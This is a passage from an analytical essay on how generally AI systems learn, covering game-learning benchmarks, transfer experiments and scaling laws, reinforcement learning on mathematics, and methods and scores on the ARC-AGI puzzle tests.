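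The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few familiar improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. Even at one hour a day, two years is more than 700 hours, so such a system would not pass Byrnes's test. The author agrees that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but expects them to resemble existing ones and to need more computing power.

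The author also blames the networks' small size, because larger networks generally need less data to reach the same accuracy. A Tesla's computer has room for at most about 32 billion weights, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. The comparison is rough, since nobody knows how many weights would match one synapse.

Counting childhood therefore removes the most extreme ratios, but probably not the whole gap. The remaining gap is evidence about how efficiently AI systems are trained. It is weaker evidence about what a trained system can do, because a model may learn new tasks quickly even if it needed an enormous amount of text to gain that ability.

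### Pretrained models on unfamiliar games

Recent studies have tested this by giving new games to models that already have broad knowledge. *Reason to Play* (2026) found that leading reasoning models progressed through games in a way that matched people's progress, while deep-learning programs trained from scratch did not. *AI GameStore* (2026), which used 100 games, had less favourable results. The models it tested, which are no longer the best available, scored 10–30% of the median human level in most of the games where they made progress, and they took 12 to 18 times as long as people to play.

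*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work does not. Players had to discover the rules over five or ten rounds. The researchers compared the models with college students, 21 to 30 of whom played each game. The models ran inside a harness, the software that manages a model's prompts, memory and tools.

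| Player | Best round | Average round | Gain from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the best human scores were higher than any model's. Those scores, shown in the first row, are from the best of more than 20 students on each game separately, so they do not describe any one person. The two strongest models beat the average of the top five students in all three columns. If we count only learning from the first round onward, the best models now learn these games at least as well as good human players do.

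The games are a good test of handling new tasks, since the models could not rely on recalling the rules. They are a weaker test of breadth because all 20 use text and a list of allowed actions. People still did better in some games that required new strategies, while models did better at long sequences of actions and precise calculations.

### Learning that lasts

*Learn2Play Bench* tested models with fixed weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points between early and late rounds when its prompt included a full record of earlier rounds, but only 0.3 when each round started without one. Critics see this dependence on a record as a basic limit. They argue that a person's skill keeps changing with the task, as when StarCraft players learn to beat an opponent's new strategy. A model with fixed weights can adapt only through information in its prompt or other stored notes.

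Notes can be a poor substitute for experience. In a game about making gems, one method gave Claude Opus 5 a summary of each round as instructions for the next. After one combination failed, the summary ruled out many others, including one that would have worked. Full records avoid this mistake, but they grow until the oldest rounds no longer fit in the model's context.

Changing the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how research has expanded beyond preventing this in a single model to include systems that spread what they learn across weights, external memory and stored skills. Researchers debate whether hand-built systems of this kind already count as a learning mechanism.

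Whether learning lasts and carries over to changed situations matters more for judging generality than where the system stores it. Li and colleagues tested whether it carries over by changing the characters, objects or layout in every round while keeping the rules. Claude Opus 5 still improved by 3.5 points per round, compared with 4.1 when nothing changed. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.2 points per round, compared with 4.9. In a game about pleasing one's boss, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again. So a model with fixed weights can learn a rule and reuse it, at least over ten rounds. That is too few to show whether a model could keep learning this way for years, as a job can require.

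## Transfer experiments: does skill at one task help with another?

Researchers use transfer experiments to test whether training on one task (the source) also helps with another (the target). These experiments test the breadth claim more directly than a fast result on a single task does, because a system that is becoming more general should improve at tasks nobody trained it on. Claude Opus 5 carried a rule from one boss to the next, but only within a single game.

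### Measures of transfer

To measure transfer, researchers compare two learners on the target task, only one of which has trained on the source. Suppose two copies of a model learn Italian and one of them has already trained on French. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| | Without French | With French | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before any Italian | 10% | 30% | Gain at the start: 20 points |
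| Italian sentences needed to reach 60% | 50,000 | 20,000 | Gain in learning speed: 2.5 times |
| Score after all available Italian training | 75% | 72% | Gain in final score: −3 points |

The last row shows negative transfer, in which training on the source makes the system worse at the target. Training on French improved the model's initial performance on the target but left its final performance slightly worse, so a claim about transfer needs to specify the measure. Most studies of language models measure only the initial gain, by testing a model on the target immediately after training it on the source.

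Comparing gains between models is harder. In an informal experiment, researchers fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-3, Babbage and the much larger Davinci, on 200 examples of one task and then 10 of another. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on only the 10. Across arithmetic, trivia and translation tasks, Babbage gained more from the first task than Davinci did. The researchers suggested that the ability to generalize grows more slowly with size than specific skills do.

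Davinci may have had less room to improve. If a small model rises from 20% to 45% and a large one from 80% to 90%, the small one gains more points (25 against 10) but removes a smaller share of its errors (31% against 50%). Larger models also tend to need fewer examples, so 200 related examples may add less to what they learn from the final 10.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, avoided this problem by measuring transfer as an amount of data. They pretrained transformers on English text and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. They also trained transformers of the same sizes on Python alone. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. When Python was scarce, their results fitted a simple formula:

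D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode words and positions. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.68 and N^β is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.68 × 774, or about 142 million characters. By this estimate, training on English text helped as much as about 475 times the Python the model saw in fine-tuning would have. The learning curves for this model give about 1,000 times when read directly, so the formula is only a rough guide for any one case.

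A model ten times larger would transfer 2.4 times as much, so by this measure larger models transfer more, contrary to the impression from Babbage and Davinci. Ten times as much Python data would make D_T only 1.5 times as large, so the multiplier would fall from 475 to about 72. Pretraining therefore helps most when there is little data for the target task.

Hernandez and colleagues also replaced half of the English with code in other programming languages, such as C and Java. For the same small model, the formula gives about 546 million characters, less than four times the figure for English alone. Most programmers would expect Java to help with Python far more than English does, so the apparent similarity of two tasks can be a poor guide to transfer between them.

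When Python training data was plentiful, small pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch, even after seeing many times more Python than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification because the weights seem to lose their ability to adapt. They did little to tune training for this case, so better settings might prevent it.

They also used the formula to explore why large models learn from a few examples. For a model the size of GPT-3, pretraining on text would be worth about 370 million characters of Python before the first example, and 300 characters of examples would multiply that by 2.8. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the range they measured and treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data. If it is roughly right, the examples seem powerful mainly because they multiply a large amount of knowledge already transferred from pretraining.

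More pretraining cannot always replace data on the target. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the error L after an amount p of pretraining and f of fine-tuning as

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

E is the error that no amount of data removes. As pretraining grows, the term with p shrinks toward zero, but G, the transfer gap, stays the same. When G is large, the model needs a lot of fine-tuning data no matter how much pretraining it has had.

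### Game agents

Researchers had earlier studied transfer in game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earn rewards. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on one set and test it on another. Agents did better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones, even with large training sets. Researchers saw similar gaps in Procgen, a later collection of 16 games built the same way. With enough levels and training, an agent can learn to play almost any CoinRun level well, but this is still skill at only one game.

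In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network, DeepMind's Gato, on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The number of tasks is evidence of range but not of transfer, because a network can learn many skills without any of them helping with the others. When the researchers trained Gato further on new tasks, its earlier training helped with some much more than with others.

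### The transfer matrix and its controls

A transfer matrix separates range from transfer. Researchers train one copy of a system on each source and test every copy on every target. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did this with a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in five text environments. The model had to shop online (WebShop), answer questions using search results (SearchQA), craft items as in the game Minecraft (TextCraft), do household tasks (ALFWorld) and move around a grid (BabyAI). These are its scores:

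| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained, but by only 3.4 points in the others. Transfer within an environment was much stronger. After training only on the easier WebShop tasks, the model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

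The most important control in a transfer experiment is a model that has had the same amount of training on unrelated material. Almost any reinforcement learning may teach a model to format its answers properly or stop at the right time, which can raise its scores on all kinds of tasks. Comparing the trained model only with the original therefore does not show that any particular skill carried over.

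In a matrix of transfer results, each training task can serve as a control for the others. Training on WebShop raised the BabyAI score by 12 points, but training in any of the other three environments also raised it, by 6 to 13 points, so most of the gain probably had nothing to do with shopping. The evidence for transfer from SearchQA to WebShop is more convincing. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, compared with 10 for TextCraft and 6 for ALFWorld, and SearchQA and WebShop both depend on writing good searches and picking out the relevant results.

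After training on BabyAI, the model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, the worst result. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list.

### Training on mathematics

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics and found that most failed to transfer their gains to other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred more of their gains than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

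Those models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They started two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's solutions, while the other got a reward for each correct answer. The average scores were:

| Tests | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
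| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and facts | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The 51.0 is the average of the four individual scores, since the 60.0 printed in the paper does not match them.

The gain in other reasoning is less impressive than it looks. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index:

Transferability = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

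For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the index for other reasoning was about 80, but it falls to about 15 without ACPBench, a planning test. The model's score on ACPBench rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later measured the original model at 54.3% on the same test. The 10.7% score therefore probably came from how the model formatted its answers or how the testers ran it, not from an inability to plan.

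Cheng and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning on two models, using 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B improved on eight of 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on six. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, improved on four and got worse on ten. Gemma had gained only a few points in mathematics, so it had little improvement to transfer. Training by imitation made Gemma worse on all 14 tests.

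Qwen's scores fell on tasks including following instructions (from 66.2% to 59.6%) and using software tools (from 30.9% to 22.7%). In one tool task, the original model correctly made a single request for facts about axolotls. After training on mathematics, it made the same request, but then generated its own continuation of the exchange and repeated the request, which made the answer wrong. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics harms other skills less than imitation does, but brings limited gains outside mathematics.

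Training on mathematics may also transfer less well than training in other domains. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, gave small models equal amounts of training in six domains. Practice in reading tables improved their accuracy at working out what a program does by 14.6 percentage points, while practice in mathematics improved it by 5.0. Mathematics and coding transferred least overall. Yang and colleagues suggest that models see so much of both in pretraining that more practice mainly sharpens skills they already have. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that training on mathematics alone generalized better than training on code alone. The two results are compatible, because mathematics can transfer better than code but less well than table reading.

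### Training on simple games

Transfer from an arcade game to mathematics would be stronger evidence of breadth. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained a model that handles images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on two games. In Snake, it chose moves for a snake that collects apples and avoids collisions. In Rotation, it judged how far an object had turned between two pictures. The training included no mathematics problems, but the model improved on several kinds of visual question:

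| Tests | Before | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D objects | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| College-level questions in many subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 |

Xie and colleagues ran a good control with Snake, training another copy of the model on the same game positions but rewarding it for matching randomly chosen moves. That copy averaged 49.4 on the first three kinds of test, compared with 49.1 before training and 62.3 after training with correct rewards. Practice with the images and the answer format therefore cannot explain the gain.

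The evidence for transfer to mathematics is weaker. The game prompts included advice on how to reason, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. With this advice in the Snake prompts, the mathematics score was 49.4. When Xie and colleagues removed it, the score was 48.0, almost the same as before training. The gain on 3D scenes was still large without the advice, with a score of 80.4. But six other models, built by different teams from the same original model and trained on reasoning problems, scored between 65 and 83 on those scenes. Some of them may have practised on similar scenes. Even so, the original model may have been performing below its ability, in which case many kinds of training could have improved its score.

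Later studies show that the gains from game training can also be very specific. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained models to interpret board games under the standard rule or its inverse. Models trained on one rule did well on other games with that rule, but did worse than before training when the rule was reversed. Training on both rules improved transfer to new games.

Robotics researchers found the same benefit from variety. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) tested three ways of training a system to correct a robot's actions. After training on two tasks, success on those tasks rose from 18% to about 90%, but success on 18 other tasks fell from about 23% to between 1% and 20%, depending on the method. Training on 16 tasks and then 112 made the drop smaller under all three methods. A result from narrow training may therefore be weak evidence of how the same method would perform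 with varied training.

### New ability or existing ability?

When training on one task improves another, the model may have gained a new ability or may have become more likely to use one it already had. Researchers try to distinguish these by giving the model many attempts. If its chance of solving a problem on one attempt is p, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

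A model that solves a problem only 0.5% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. If training merely makes existing solutions more frequent, it should raise the score for one attempt much more than the score for 1,024. Cheng and colleagues found the following percentages for Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics:

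| Test | One attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| CodeContests (competition programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| BoxNet (a reasoning puzzle) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

On AIME 2024 and CodeContests, training mostly made the model better at reaching solutions it could already find. The BoxNet result looks more like a new ability, and it is also a case of transfer, since the training contained only mathematics. The two AIME results are less informative than their percentages make them look, because each test has only 30 problems. The changes at 1,024 attempts came from two problems lost and two gained. Three of those four changes depended on one to three correct answers, some of which could be lucky guesses because AIME answers are whole numbers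 below 1,000.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the model used before and after training, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16. In one programming problem, the original always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to check. This does not prove that the method was new to the model, because a method the original used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

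Other results support the explanation that the models already had the ability. *Select and Improve* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly refines patterns of reasoning from pretraining and does not create entirely new behaviour, although it does help models chain several difficult steps together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. The models' error in pretraining predicted how well they did after a given amount of reinforcement learning. This fits the same explanation, but better pretraining could also help a model learn new things faster.

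The clearest evidence comes from training models on one kind of task and testing them on another. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on ordinary chat requests and used a second network to score their answers. The models improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Chat requests are unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so the models probably had much of the skill before this training.

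Reinforcement learning did teach AlphaZero chess from scratch, but that took 44 million games. Cheng and colleagues' training runs used only about 1.6 million answers, so their results do not show the limit of what longer training could do. Models can also solve hard problems by chaining familiar steps, and AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics. But if short training on mathematics mainly draws out existing skill, the resulting transfer is mostly due to pretraining.

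### Must labs train for each domain?

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that progress is more piecemeal than it looks. Ng accepts that language models are far more general than earlier systems, but says that to improve a model in a particular area of medicine or finance, a lab may have to collect and clean a lot of data for that area. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng says people generalize more widely after reading much less text and practising for much less time.

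Xi and colleagues found that training in one environment did little to improve performance in the others. Hernandez and colleagues likewise found that, for Python tasks, training on Python was much better than training on other programming languages, and they recommended using data from the target task wherever possible.

That recommendation also points to a weakness in Ng's argument. If direct training works better than transfer, a lab that wants a good browser agent will train its model on browser tasks even when the model generalizes well. Employers train capable people for particular jobs for the same reason. A lab's decision to train on a task is therefore weak evidence about what its model could do without that training.

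The results from chat training are better evidence against Ng, because they show large gains in mathematics and code without practice in either. But in the other direction, *Where and What to Reward?* found that training with a program that checks answers produced limited gains on open-ended requests, whichever prompts the researchers used. Larger gains required a network that judged the answers. A lab might therefore need fewer separate training programmes than Ng's account suggests, but it could not rely on mathematics alone.

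Varied training may further reduce the need for the work that Ng describes. It made transfer less harmful for the robots and improved it in the board games. AdA's fast learning also came after varied training, though only within its own simulated world. If this holds for language models, that work could gradually become less necessary, because each new domain would add to the variety of their training.

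One can test this by checking whether each new domain takes less training than the one before. Xi and colleagues ran a similar test, training a model on WebShop and then on TextCraft. Its final TextCraft score was 82.5, only 1.6 points higher than that of a model trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. A large gain in learning speed would be stronger evidence against Ng's view, since each further domain would then need less training.

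## Static puzzle tests: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles, first published in 2019, follows a different rule, which is meant to keep practice on one from helping much with the next. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Both are static, meaning that the solver sees the whole puzzle at once and only has to give an answer. The best score was about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. This improvement could mean that AI systems learned to reason about new problems, or that developers made the puzzles more familiar to them.

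### A puzzle from examples to answer

A puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids, usually three, and one or more further grids without a partner. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to the unpaired grid. Cells come in ten colours, which language models usually receive as the digits 0 to 9. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, but a small invented puzzle shows the idea:

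```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
3 0 0     0 0 0    0 2 0     0 0 0    7 0 1     ? ? ?
0 0 6  →  0 0 0    0 0 0  →  0 2 0    0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     3 0 6    4 8 0     4 8 0    7 0 0     ? ? ?
```

In example 1, the 3 and the 6 drop to the bottom row. In example 2, the 2 stops on top of the 8, so the coloured cells behave like falling bricks. In the test grid, the upper 7 should come to rest on the lower one, and the 1 should reach the bottom. The rows of the answer, from top to bottom, are 0 0 0, 7 0 0 and 7 0 1. The solver must produce the whole grid and has two attempts. An attempt fails if a single cell is wrong.

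Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple spatial relations and counting, which children usually have before the age of four. The falling bricks puzzle, for instance, requires the idea that one object can block another. Chollet's formula would require measuring how much a solver knew beforehand. Nobody can measure that, so the test is designed to make prior knowledge irrelevant beyond a minimum that everyone shares.

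### Hidden puzzles and human scores

ARC-AGI-2 has a public training set, which shows the format and the core knowledge, and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each: public, semi-private and private. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, scores commercial models on the semi-private set, which could leak because the puzzles pass through the companies' servers. It uses the private set for the final scoring of an annual competition, whose entries run offline.

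Human scores depend on how they are measured. Two people who took the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, but *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 64% for people on the somewhat easier public set. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two people solved each puzzle kept for the final test. Chollet and colleagues conclude that people can solve all of it, which is true of the group but is little evidence of how the average person would score. If ten people tried every puzzle and only two solved each one, the average score would be 20%.

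### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The leading entries in the first public competition, in 2020, used program search. Their developers wrote a library of small operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, and the computer tried combinations until one reproduced all the examples. With 100 operations there are 100 million possible sequences of four, so the search could reach only short programs. Scores then improved slowly for several years, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Language models were no better at first. On ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports scores of 91% for people, 52% for the winning program from 2020 and 25% for GPT-4.

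| Date | System | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner, program search | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% |
| 2024 | Competition winner, test-time training | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 54% |
| December 2024 | Early version of OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 76% to 88% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner, test-time training | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.0% |
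| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

The two o3 scores are for low and high reasoning effort. The figures for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists several Anthropic and Google models above 90%.

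Chen's result is less exposed to leaks than those of the commercial models, because the private puzzles are never shared outside the competition. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the competition's 85% target and that all the winning systems can run offline. The winner a year earlier scored 24%.

### Test-time training

The winners in 2024 and 2025 both used test-time training, which changes a network's weights separately for each puzzle. A typical version works like this:

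1. Before the competition, developers train a network on public puzzles and on large numbers of artificial ones.
2. When a hidden puzzle arrives, the program turns its examples into practice problems. If there are three, each takes a turn as the question while the other two serve as examples.
3. The program makes altered copies of these problems by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. With eight orientations and ten colourings, three problems become 240.
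4. It trains the network briefly on the copies.
5. The network answers the real question in several orientations and colourings. The program reverses the changes and submits the two answers with the most support.
6. The program restores the original weights before it starts the next puzzle.

The fourth step resembles MAML's inner loop in few-shot image classification, and again it is unclear how much of the learning happened earlier. NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights, and Chollet and colleagues note that the team's entry made heavy use of artificial puzzles. The model learned from three examples during the test, but only after training on many similar problems.

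### Refinement loops

A refinement loop improves a candidate solution repeatedly with the help of feedback. On ARC puzzles the feedback is free, because any proposed rule can be run on the examples. Suppose a language model tackles the falling bricks by writing a program:

1. The model's first program moves every coloured cell to the bottom row.
2. The software around the model runs the program on the examples. Example 1 comes out right, but in example 2 the program puts the 2 where the 8 should be.
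3. The model sees the mistake and revises the program so that a cell stops when it meets another.
4. The software runs the new version. Both examples now come out right, so it applies the program to the test grid and submits the result.

Evolutionary refinement loops start with many programs, keep those that come closest to solving the puzzle and ask the model for variations on them. Jeremy Berman's system, which won an ARC Prize award in 2025, evolved instructions in plain English instead of code. Chollet and colleagues also count test-time training as a refinement loop, with the network's weights as the program.

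A loop built by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Prices soon fell, and *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) lists a system from the company Imbue that reached 95.1% by mid-2026 at $8.71 per puzzle, using the later Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Reasoning models also check and revise their own work without outside software. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Chollet and colleagues expected developers to build general forms of these check-and-revise loops into their commercial systems, which may partly explain why scores rose so fast in 2026.

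Running code in a loop does not help a model that cannot come up with good candidate solutions. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes an agent that could run code three times per attempt. It solved 5 of 20 test inputs, compared with 7 and 4 in two runs in which the model answered directly. Stronger entries combined several methods. Frieder's system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-weight language model. Independent agents wrote and tested programs in separate workspaces, and a further step inspected their solutions and revised the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together.

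Another weakness of feedback from two or three examples is that a wrong program can pass them all, as the falling bricks also show. A program that sorts the digits in each column from smallest to largest reproduces both examples and even gets the test grid right. It would fail only on a grid where a larger digit sat above a smaller one, such as an 8 above a 2.

### Small models trained only on puzzles

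Some researchers have excluded general knowledge by training systems from random weights on grid puzzles alone. These systems cannot hold a conversation or add up a bill, so their scores show how well a narrow system can do on the tests.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It searches for the most compact description of the puzzle's grids. Such a description has to use the pattern the grids share, and that pattern also fills in the missing answer. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that trains for an hour and a half on the examples from all the puzzles, including those it will be tested on, with the test answers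 hidden.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | 45% | 8% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a pretrained language model | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Some of the small systems were tested on different sets of puzzles from the language models, so small differences in score mean little. But TRM's 45% is more than twice the winning score of 2020, and it came from a network that can do nothing except solve these puzzles, so a score at that level on ARC-AGI-1 is no evidence of breadth.

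These systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, but later results were better. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score of 24%. Program search without any neural network also does better than one might expect. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle.

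CompressARC is in one way the best example of fast learning here, since it starts with no experience of other puzzles and gets its answer from two or three examples. Its designers built in some knowledge of grids, such as treating all colours alike. By Chollet's definition, it learns efficiently within a very narrow range of tasks. GPT-6.2 can handle a much wider range, but it has had an unknown amount of relevant practice.

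The small systems show that the early gains in score required no general ability. None of them comes close to 90%, so they do not prove that a narrow system could win today's competition.

### New reasoning, or a densely sampled space?

Developers can prepare for ARC's hidden puzzles without seeing them, although the puzzles were supposed to make this impossible. They can produce so many similar puzzles that any hidden one will closely resemble some in the training data. Researchers call this dense sampling of the task space.

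*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) shows that such puzzles are easy to mass-produce. Its generator combines a layout that sets the scene, a selector that picks out certain objects, and an action that changes them. One combination is "Recolour the objects inside the box". The generator can express every ConceptARC puzzle this way and make thousands of new ones.

Suppose a generator combines 40 layouts, 40 selectors and 40 actions to make 64,000 kinds of puzzle. If a model is trained on 6,400 of these, chosen at random, nine out of ten hidden puzzles will be combinations absent from its training, yet each action will have appeared in about 160 training puzzles. Whether a hidden puzzle counts as new therefore depends on whether we look at the combination or its parts. Vakde notes that in the real test, every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears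 in the training puzzles.

ARC Prize found a sign of heavy exposure to ARC while testing Gemini 3. The prompt presented the puzzles as lists of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's displays use those colours for 3 and 6. As ARC Prize (2025) argues, the model must have learned this colour code from ARC material in its training data.

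Gemini 3's use of the colour code shows that the model had seen enough ARC puzzles to recognize the format from numbers alone. It does not show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles. Knowing the code could not have helped it much, because a puzzle's rule is the same whether 3 is green or blue. Chollet and colleagues believe that this familiarity with ARC is raising scores on both tests, but they cannot tell by how much, or whether developers intended it.

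Results on newly made puzzles support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Mondorf and colleagues gave eight open-weight reasoning models 1,600 puzzles from their generator. The models averaged 31%, compared with 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023. But the new puzzles may be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the answer appears as coloured stripes over the grid rather than as a simple bar. None of the eight models is among those that now lead ARC-AGI-2.

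The same researchers also trained VARC, a network with 18 million weights, from scratch on the three examples in each of the 1,600 puzzles, and it got 17.6% of new test inputs right. With 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4% right, while the best pretrained model got 63.5% right with three. Dense sampling within each puzzle thus let a narrow learner outscore general models that had to infer the rule from very few examples. Developers cannot do exactly this in the competition, since hidden puzzles come with only a few examples, but they can train on as many similar puzzles as they like.

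The case that these systems really reason is that no amount of practice on other puzzles supplies the rule of a hidden one. Without internet access, Chen's system found rules it had never been given for more than nine puzzles in ten. Chollet and colleagues themselves credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning an ability to adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what the models know.

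These two explanations are compatible. Practice makes the parts familiar, but the system still has to find the right combination from two or three examples. The scores are therefore good evidence that current systems can quickly infer new rules within this family of puzzles. They are much weaker evidence about problems whose parts are also unfamiliar. Testing those calls for a different format. ARC Prize switched to interactive games in ARC-AGI-3 and is planning an ARC-AGI-4.

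### Correct answers from the wrong rule

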